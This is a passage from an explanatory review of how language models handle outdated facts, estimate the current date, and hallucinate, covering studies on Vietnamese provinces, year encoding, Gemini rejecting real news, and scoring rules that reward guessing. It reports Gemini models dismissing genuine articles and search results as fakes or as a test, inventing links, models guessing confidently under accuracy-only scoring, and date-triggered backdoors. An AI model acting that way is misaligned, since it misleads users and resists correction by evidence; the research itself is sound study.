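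*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* proposes the frequency explanation but tests it only indirectly. The researchers compared finished models of different sizes and families, rather than counting how often each name appeared in the training text or following one model through its training. The conflict rate rose from 4.1% in the smallest model to 10.3% in the largest, but those two models also differ in training text and cutoff.

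The dates of the changes fit the frequency explanation somewhat better. If frequency matters, conflicts should be common for changes shortly before a model's cutoff, when the training data contains enough text about the new name for the model to learn it but still far more about the old one. For even later changes, the model may not have learned the new name at all, so there would be no conflict. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. Llama, which has a later cutoff, also had many for changes from 2022 to 2024.

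A comparison of the two Qwen models, however, suggests that the number of mentions alone does not decide which name a model gives. The models share their training data, so if it did, they should have conflicts over many of the same facts. Before filtering, only 38 of the smaller model's conflicts, out of about 210, also occur in the larger one. The smaller model may have learned fewer of the new names, and where the old and new names were nearly tied, chance may have led the models to different answers. Either way, counting mentions would not be enough to predict which facts a given model gets wrong. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on text that mentions the old and new answers different numbers of times.

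### Larger models and Vietnam's new provinces

Vietnam's cut from 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025 provided a test for much larger models. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Kimi, which province various old wards belong to. When the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation, 20 models gave the new province for at least half of the test wards, the threshold Phan and Nguyen set for knowing about the reform.

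When the question didn't mention the reform or a date, 14 of the 20 models gave only the new province in at most 11% of cases. When the question began with "as of" and a recent month, six of the 20 gave only the new province every time, but Claude Haiku 5.5 did so just 20% of the time. Without a date, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave only the new province about half the time, while the earlier Claude models that knew of the reform did so at most 10% of the time.

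The models wrote these answers themselves, and most of the answers came from commercial models with post-training. The study therefore addresses two of the main doubts about the work on small base models, although it covers only one reform in one language. It can't settle the frequency question, because Phan and Nguyen did not measure the training data.

One objection is that a user who names a district that no longer exists may well want the province it used to be in. To test whether the old address prompted the old answer, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards under their new official names. Among names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85% to 93% of cases. The wording of the original question seems to explain much of the problem for those two Claude models, but not for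 DeepSeek.

The position of the date also affects the answer. Many chatbots put today's date in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the user doesn't see. Phan and Nguyen tried this with 12 models that had reasoning (writing intermediate steps before answering) switched off, and ten still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases. Replacing that date with an "as of" phrase in the question cut GPT-6's rate of such answers by 74 percentage points. With reasoning on, the phrase eliminated these answers in seven of eight models, while GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave them in 70% to 78% of cases when the date was in the system prompt. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may only indicate when the conversation takes place, while one in the question limits what the user is asking about.

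Adding a date to the question is therefore an easy fix when the model has learned the new fact, but it can introduce errors about facts that haven't changed. For wards whose province had kept its name, adding the date led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to name a neighbouring province instead, and their accuracy fell by 18 to 21 percentage points.

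## How a model judges today's date, and why it may reject real news

A language model has no clock. It can get today's date from the developer's instructions or from a tool such as web search. Otherwise it has to guess from its training data, and the guess is usually too early because that data ends well before people use the model. If a model assumes it is 2024, a news report from 2026 seems to come from the future, and the model may conclude that the report is fake.

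### Dates in the system prompt

Anthropic's apps give Claude the current date in the system prompt at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. These prompts don't apply when another company's software connects to Claude directly, so that software's developers have to supply the date themselves.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian documentation page, includes the model's system prompt in English. The prompt lists the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff and has a placeholder for the current date and time. Anthropic instructs the model to answer "the way a highly informed individual in May 2026 would" when talking to someone from the current date. If a user asks who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims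 about events after the cutoff that it can't check.

The model needs both today's date and the date of its own cutoff. Anthropic published this version of the prompt on 9 November 2026, just over five months after the model's reliable knowledge ended. Today's date alone would not reveal that gap, because models often give the wrong date for their own cutoff.

Anthropic also puts a little news in the prompt. In June 2026, it suspended access to two other Claude models for nearly three weeks to comply with US export controls. The suspension came after Opus 5's cutoff, so the prompt includes a short account of it and an instruction not to deny that it happened. A company can do this for a few events it expects users to ask about, but not for all the news since the cutoff.

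In the similar prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, the date appears only once, a few lines from the end. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that this makes sense for caching, which stores the computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it up to the first change in the text. If the date were at the top, the system would have to process the whole prompt again whenever the date changed.

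Software has to insert the current date each time, because a date typed into a prompt by hand soon becomes wrong. Google has advised developers who use Gemini 3 Flash to add the sentence "Remember it is 2025 this year." Anyone who added it in December 2025 and didn't update it was giving the model the wrong year within weeks.

### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

Without a date in the context, a model falls back on a default date learned in training. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University measured this default in two ways.

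The first measure is the year that a model's verbs imply. The researchers gave a model openings such as "In 1960 there", covering a long series of years, and looked at the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" put the year in the past, while "is", "are" and "will" put it in the present or future. The implied year is the first one for which the present and future words together are more probable than the past words. For example, a model might give the past words 51% and the present and future words 43% after "In 2023 there", but 38% and 55% after "In 2024 there". Its implied year would be 2024.

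The second measure is the average of the years in a model's responses to ten prompts about the current year, such as "Write a story about the current year, starting with the current year".

The implied year comes from pretraining. Across 13 base models, it differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. However, that method was designed to date a model's knowledge of Wikipedia, not the end of its training data. RedPajama's training data ended in June 2023. Its implied year was 2021, while the perplexity method gave mid-2019.

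Van Adrichem's team also counted how often each verb followed a phrase such as "In 2021 there" in samples of Olmo 2's public training data. Olmo 2 was pretrained in two stages, and the counts implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage's data and 2024 for the second's. The years implied by the two Olmo 2 models they tested also moved later, from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second. The models seem to have learned the current year from the tenses people use when writing about each year.

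The models tended to answer questions about recent events with facts from earlier years. The researchers asked about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base Olmo 2 models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts, and an older answer that had once been correct for 81%. Other researchers have also found that models tend to give older answers to questions about office-holders.

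Olmo 2 learned to state a consistent year only in post-training. Before that, the version with a billion weights gave different years for different prompts, averaging 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example responses, it gave 2023 every time. The probability it assigned to its answer rose from about 6% to 60%.

To find out why, the researchers repeated this step with altered examples. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave one year for every prompt, but that year was 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, the model answered 2223. This suggests that learning to follow instructions makes the answer consistent, and that the years in the examples determine which year the model gives.

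### Changing one year without the other

A developer who supplies a date wants the model to use it in everything it writes. Van Adrichem's team tested this with the system prompt "The current year is", followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. In a small Olmo 2 model post-trained with a dated system prompt, the stated year matched the prompt's year in 94.6% of cases. The implied year matched in only 1.7%, or about six cases. It always fell between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched at most twelve of the years tested.

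The researchers then changed the weights of the same small model in two ways. They trained it on examples with shifted years, and separately made small edits to selected weights, aimed at either the stated year or the implied year. The table shows three of the eight target years, with the stated year first and the implied year second.

| Target | System prompt | Training on shifted years | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at the implied year |
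|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2024 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Training on shifted years moved the implied year part of the way to targets in the near future but had almost no effect for distant targets. The implied year matched the target exactly in one of the eight cases. The edits aimed at the implied year brought it within six years of all eight targets, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. The researchers applied the two kinds of edit separately, and applying both to one model might work better.

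The two years probably change separately because the model computes them differently. In the Olmo 2 model with 7 billion weights, the researchers found that a single direction in the hidden state at the year's last token controlled the tense. Using a narrower form of activation patching, they copied the value along this direction from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another, and the verb changed to suit the first year. They found no comparable shared mechanism when they asked for the date in four different ways, as the parts of the model that mattered changed with the wording.

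The 1.7% figure comes from a very small model, and some larger ones did better. With a date in the system prompt, Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, always stated the target year, and its implied year matched in 53% of cases. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. The 9-billion-weight version also always stated the target year, but its implied year matched in only 1% of cases, and Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights stated the right year in only 30%. Many of the target years were also decades or centuries from the present, whereas a developer usually needs to move a model forward by a year or two.

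The study doesn't test whether a model with an old implied year is more likely to reject news, but it shows that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that the model will treat that year as the present in the rest of its work. Phan and Nguyen's results on Vietnamese provinces support this, since a date in the system prompt often failed to produce the newer answer.

### Gemini and the news from the future

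Users of Google's Gemini models have published some of the clearest examples of date confusion. In April 2025, one user found a note in Gemini 2.5's reasoning that dates in 2025 were "far in the future" and that the user's system clock was probably wrong. The user's post on a Google forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, includes the model's reply when asked what day it was. The reply contained an apology for the mistake but still placed the present in 2024, describing 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

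The best-known case followed in November, when Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had access to Gemini 3 a day before its release. He told the model that the date was 17 November 2025, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* describes how Karpathy then gave it news articles, images and Google search results. Gemini called them AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images.

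Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. When he turned it on, Gemini found the same headlines, wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) mentions other people who had argued with language models about facts such as who their political leaders were.

Search ended the argument in this exchange, possibly because search results are harder for a user to fake than pasted articles. But in examples from the following months, Gemini 3 doubted search results too.

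In February 2026, a user posted excerpts from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. The user had asked who led the US Department of War, and the search results included 2026 news that mentioned a second Trump term. In its reasoning, the model described this as a sign of "alternate reality or satire", but its answer correctly named Pete Hegseth. When the user asked for the leading language models, the model treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as speculation about the future in its reasoning.

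A third question was about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. The model's reasoning described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that someone was testing how it handled made-up information. The context gave the correct date, 12 February 2026, but the model took this as further evidence of a test. When asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the system clock was wrong and whether the user wanted predictions.

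The user reported that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer but spent a lot of time and text working through hypothetical situations. One person selected these examples, so they can't show how often the problem occurs. Google also displays only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may leave out steps. But the examples show that a model can give a current answer while reasoning as if the evidence for it were fictional.

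The confusion could do more harm in longer tasks. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. In its reasoning, the model treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". A model that mistakes news for fiction may polish the style but leave factual mistakes uncorrected.

The product a model runs in probably matters too. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes asking Gemini for references in Antigravity, a coding tool. It gave links that didn't exist and explained that 2026 was still in the future. The Gemini chat app gave the same user several good, current links. The user wondered whether the coding version was trained differently, but different search access or instructions could also explain the results.

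### Where Gemini's doubts came from

In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind traced much of this behaviour to the example responses that Gemini learned from in post-training. An old cutoff can't fully explain it, because every model has a cutoff and some readily accept a later date.

The team gave models 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. Another language model checked whether each response, including its reasoning, expressed doubt that the year was 2026. The date-confusion score is the share of responses that did.

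For the main experiment, the researchers trained several copies of the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's post-training data, but with responses from different "teacher" models. One copy learned from the responses in Olmo's own data, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Three others learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, respectively.

The copy that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion, but the copies that learned from Olmo's data, Kimi and GLM did not. All the copies had the same pretraining, so they had the same knowledge and cutoff. A model with old knowledge can therefore still accept a document from 2026 if its post-training examples teach it to.

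The researchers then mixed the two sets of responses at random. Date confusion rose smoothly as the share of Gemini responses grew, which suggests that the habit doesn't depend on one or two unusual examples. Some examples still mattered far more than others. The researchers separated the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date from the other 9,266, and treated the two groups differently.

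| Responses to the 734 date-related prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo data | date confusion |
| Olmo data | Gemini | no date confusion |
| none (prompts removed) | Gemini | date confusion almost unchanged |

The last row is surprising because removing the date-related responses, which seem to teach the habit, doesn't get rid of it. Developers often try to filter out bad behaviour this way. Removal leaves the model without any examples of how to handle dates, and it can still generalise from over 9,000 other Gemini responses. Replacing the date-related responses instead gives it 734 examples of handling dates differently.

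Google DeepMind suggests that date confusion comes mostly from the responses about dates but also fits the rest of Gemini's assistant persona, so it returns when those responses are missing. A simpler possibility is that other responses still contain milder forms of the doubt. The team calls its results preliminary and does not claim to know which explanation is right. It also has not identified what in the remaining responses passes on the confusion.

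The experiment suggests that developers should correct a teacher model before using its responses to train other models. If the teacher learns to accept later dates, models trained on its responses can learn to do the same. Filtering the responses of an uncorrected teacher would probably help much less.

### How much suspicion is reasonable

A model that accepted every claim about the present would be easy to fool. People ask questions with false premises, paste in hoaxes they believe, and forge articles or screenshots. Attackers can also exploit the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite research in which a change of year triggers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. But a model that is too suspicious denies real events, as some chatbots did after the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

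How suspicious a model should be depends on the date. Take the invented club Northport again, where Beck was coach at the model's cutoff in March 2025. In June 2026, a user pastes in a report that Beck has left. The odds that the report is true are

odds before the report × (chance of seeing such a report if Beck left ÷ chance of seeing it if Beck stayed)

Suppose a third of clubs change coach within fifteen months, so the odds that Beck has left are 1 to 2 before the report. Suppose also that a user is 30 times as likely to paste in such a report if Beck left as if he stayed. The odds then become 15 to 1, so the report is about 94% likely to be true.

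If the model wrongly puts the date at April 2025, one month after its cutoff, the same rate of turnover gives only about a 2.7% chance that Beck has already gone. The model then gives the same report just a 45% chance of being true, even though its estimate of the user's honesty is unchanged.

The error is worse if the report is dated July 2025. The model's estimate of today's date is earlier than that, so it concludes the report is fake, since no genuine report could carry a future date. More evidence doesn't help, because additional articles with future dates just look like a more elaborate hoax. This would explain why Karpathy couldn't persuade Gemini with articles and images, and Gemini's conclusion was fairly logical given the wrong date.

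A model should therefore reconsider its estimate of the date before it doubts the news. Even without a date in the context, it could make a better guess than its cutoff. The invented model came out six months after its March 2025 cutoff. If people use it evenly over the following year, the average question arrives in March 2026, twelve months after the cutoff, so that month is a much better default.

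A model should also expect surprises. If 1,000 possible events would each astonish a well-informed reader, and each has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, about ten will happen that year. The model still needs evidence for any particular claim, but strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject one that several independent news outlets report.

A model with search should look up a surprising claim and answer normally if reliable sources confirm it. A model that can't search can often help without deciding whether the claim is true. If the Northport user wants a letter welcoming Falk, the model can write it and add that its information, from early 2025, still lists Beck. Summarising or editing a document depends even less on whether the claim is true.

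More caution makes sense when a forger would profit from the answer. If a user pastes in a notice that a supplier has changed its bank account and asks for a payment to the new account, the model should ask for independent confirmation, whatever the date on the notice.

Anthropic's instruction to neither confirm nor deny events after the model's training cutoff suits an unsupported claim that the model can't check. It would be too cautious a response to Karpathy's articles and search results, which were good evidence even though a user supplied them. The model would have done better to reply that the articles appeared genuine and described events after its cutoff, but that it couldn't verify them without search.

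## Why models guess when they are uncertain

Models also give confident wrong answers about facts that don't change over time. In May 2025, the OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such answers in two steps. Pretraining produces a model that makes up facts it had too little text to learn, and the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. A revised version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment on four commercial models.

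### From judging statements to producing them

The first step links writing text to the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free text and the other half are random errors. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement if the probability is above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The researchers prove that

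err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong.
- err_iiv is the share of statements in the test that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and wrong.
- δ concerns the statements above the threshold. It is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of real text.

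In one example, the text mentions 1,000 people equally often, and a model always gives the correct birthday for 800 of them. For the other 200, it picks any of 365 dates with equal probability. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. The model's probability for each of the 200 true birthdays falls just below the threshold, so it wrongly classifies these birthdays as false. They make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The other 800 birthdays account for 80% of both the model's output and the real text, so δ is zero.

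The bound is then 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The formula includes the factor of 2 because valid statements are only half of the test. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because a random date is right one time in 365.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be close to 1, so the bound would be trivial. Pretraining doesn't produce such a model, because it rewards accurate prediction of real text. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to make δ small. A pretrained model that lacks some facts will therefore make some up, even if its training text contains no errors.

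### Facts that appear only once

Applying this to real facts requires knowing how many of them a model has had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate that number for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, by counting those that appear exactly once in the training text. Alan Turing originated the idea, using the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new.

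Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The chance that the next such statement is about somebody new is then roughly 20%. The model may have memorised many of those 200 birthdays, but so many single mentions suggest that the text leaves out many other people's birthdays, which the model couldn't work out from anything else in the text.

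If sr is the share of facts that appear once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term is large unless there is a lot of data. With a single-mention share of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a δ of zero, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. The often-quoted version, that a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear only once, is the limit for very large datasets.

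The bound is consistent with models rarely getting a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training text. But models have also been notorious for making up book and article references, even though real ones usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database. Missing facts don't explain errors in letter counting either. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it reads tokens rather than letters, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got it right.

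The theory also defines truth narrowly. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala defined a fact as anything that the source of the training text could contain. A true statement that is absent from Wikipedia would then count as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The 2025 paper allows any division into valid and wrong statements, but it still assumes that the training text is correct. The bound therefore applies to fabricated answers. It doesn't cover outdated answers, such as naming Beck as Northport's coach, which was correct when the invented model's training text was written.

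### How scoring rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" about everything it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability c of being right, guessing earns c points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever c is above zero. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

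A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose it deducts t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence level between 0 and 1. On average, a guess then earns

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Guessing beats abstaining if the expected score from guessing, c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying this score by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence, c, exceeds t.

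If a model is 60% confident in an answer, plain accuracy scoring makes the answer worth +0.6. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the same answer is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, but this is a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.)

The penalty can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example of 100 football clubs, the model was 90% confident about 60 famous clubs and 30% confident about 40 obscure ones. The table compares a model that answers every question with one that abstains on the obscure clubs.

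| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 66 | 34 | 66 | 32 | −36 |
| Abstain on obscure clubs | 54 | 6 | 54 | 48 | 36 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests give no credit for abstaining. These include SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software fixes work, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" could score lower than a reply with factual errors under the grading instructions.

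Test scores influence models because developers use them to choose training data and methods. Post-training rewards can influence models more directly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that if a mistake and an abstention score the same, guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of any real model's guessing it causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

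The researchers also want each test question to include the penalty for a wrong answer, which they call an open rubric. Some exams, such as India's JEE, deduct marks for wrong answers, and students know this in advance. A model given the penalty can guess when it is zero and decline to answer when it is high. If the penalty is hidden, no single level of caution is best for every test.

### Accuracy and errors on SimpleQA

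OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a test of short factual questions that counts right answers, wrong answers and questions the model did not attempt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper of the same name, uses the test to compare two OpenAI models.

| Model | Right (accuracy) | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
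| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than the newer model, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 and the newer model −4. A ranking by accuracy alone can therefore hide a large difference in how often models are wrong. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that scoring made o4-mini guess more.

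For the *Nature* paper, the team repeated the comparison and then told both models to make their best guess. With that instruction, the newer model, which the paper calls GPT-5-mini, abstained on 1.5% of questions, down from 63.2%. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra ones were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction, so most of the answers it had been withholding would have been wrong.

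The main experiment tested a simple check on four larger models. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained when it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows the results without and with the check. The error rates follow from the accuracy and the net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
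|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check removed between two and four wrong answers for each right one. A developer who cared about errors would probably adopt it, but losing right answers lowers accuracy, so a developer who measured only accuracy would reject it.

Telling the models that they would lose 1 point for each error also helped, even without the check. GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with smaller gains for the other two. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

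Kalai and colleagues also report that, with open rubrics, the check improved scores even when errors carried no penalty. But in that case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

### Measuring calibration

A model can follow the threshold rule only if its confidence is about right. Researchers often check this with binned calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

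calibration error = Σ (bin's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The perfectly calibrated model in the example of the 100 clubs has a calibration error of zero. A model that gave all 100 answers 66% confidence and got 66 right would also have an error of zero, but its confidence would not help decide which answers to withhold.

The Brier score distinguishes these two models. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The first model scores 0.138 and the second 0.224.

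Neither calibration error nor the Brier score measures how often a user gets a false answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every answer wrong and still have no calibration error if it gave each one 0% confidence. Its Brier score would also be perfect. If every answer were correct and the model still gave each one 0% confidence, its calibration error would be the worst possible.

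Post-training can make calibration worse. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the base model gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase the reward its outputs receive.

Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that the right answer is Beck and a 40% chance that it is Ruiz. In pretraining, a model scores best by giving the names those same probabilities. If it chose its answers in that proportion, it would be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always answered "Beck". Training that rewards only right answers therefore pushes the probability the model gives "Beck" towards 100%, even though the evidence hasn't improved.

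Worse calibration isn't always a bad sign, because the δ in the error bound compares a model's output with its training text, not its confidence with its accuracy. A model that outputs "I don't know" whenever it should will probably use the phrase much more often than web pages do, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model that doesn't hallucinate to be poorly calibrated in this sense, though its confidence in the answers it does give could still be accurate.

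### Late-2026 models on a test with penalties

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, which covers subjects such as law, health, business and software. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer cancels out a right one. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

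About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67. The October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong, and it abstains or answers only partly on the remaining 9%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't right. These figures imply a rate of about 57% for Fable 5.2. It leads because it can answer so many of the questions, but when it can't answer one, it still gives a wrong answer more often than not.

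Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Which approach is better depends on how serious an error is. Fable 5.2 would score about −29 if its answers stayed the same and each error carried a penalty of 9. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would score higher even if it got only a fifth of the questions right.

A low rate by itself is not much of an achievement. In an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a model with only a billion weights had the lowest rate, 1%. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori, where a small model with no knowledge of the language can decline to answer, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate whether it is enough.

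### Training models to abstain or state their confidence

Several research groups have added a penalty for wrong answers to post-training. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A method called TruthRL sets λ to 1, which makes the threshold 50%, while Reinforced Hesitation trains separate models with different values of λ.

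*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticizes such fixed penalties because they give each trained model only one level of caution. Its method, RLEC, trains a single model to work with different confidence targets. The researchers report that the model largely kept its general abilities and that its calibration was competitive with other methods. This comes close to what Kalai and colleagues want from open rubrics, since one model could then guess more freely in a quiz than when answering questions about medication.

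Changing the model may not be the best approach, though. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared reinforcement learning with a learned answer selector and a calibrated filter that uses the model's confidence. The selector produced the clearest gain. On the TriviaQA question set, it let through more answers than the filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong.

*CalibraRL* (2026) applies similar training to models that answer from documents, and discourages needless abstention as well as wrong answers. It measures confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. This requires no extra prompts or repeated answers, but easy words can inflate the average. If a model gives five routine tokens a probability of 99% each and the coach's name 30%, the average is 87.5%, even though the name, the only word that matters, is probably wrong. Shorter answers reduce this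 problem.

A model can also learn to state its confidence as a number. The Brier score, where lower is better, is a suitable basis for the reward because it favours honesty. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% gives an average score of 0.40, while stating 60% gives 0.24, the lowest possible. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares different rewards. It uses a second prompt after each answer to get the model's confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. For two small models, the researchers also used another language model to check whether each response was an abstention, because training could change how often a model answers as well as the confidence it states.

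### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from an unsure model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's summary, it is better for a model to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to confidently state something that may be wrong. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 and made honesty and transparency one of its five main values.

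Kalai and colleagues note that the 2025 spec ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't give numbers. The ranking alone doesn't determine whether a model should answer when it is 60% confident. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and no answer scores 0. The model should answer if a wrong answer loses a fraction of a point and abstain if it loses 3 points, yet both penalties fit the ranking.

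Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. Honesty comes under ethics, which generally takes priority over helpfulness if the two conflict. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* includes being calibrated in its list of the parts of honesty that the constitution names. For Claude, this includes admitting that it doesn't know something when that matters. But Askell and Carlsmith also reject help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". Like OpenAI, Anthropic leaves how much doubt is enough to training and the model's judgement.

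### Objections to rewarding abstention

Users may prefer an answer even when the model is unsure. Someone trying to recall what an acronym stands for loses little from a wrong guess, and a guess with a 60% chance of being right may be a good start for a search. Kalai and colleagues agree that the harm from an error depends on the situation, and contrast acronyms with the weight limit of a lift. A model can often serve users in both situations by giving its best guess and saying that it is a guess. But a test that scores answers only as right, wrong or abstentions can't properly reward a hedged answer such as "I would guess Beck". People also rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that responds well to stated penalties for errors may still misjudge what an ordinary user wants.

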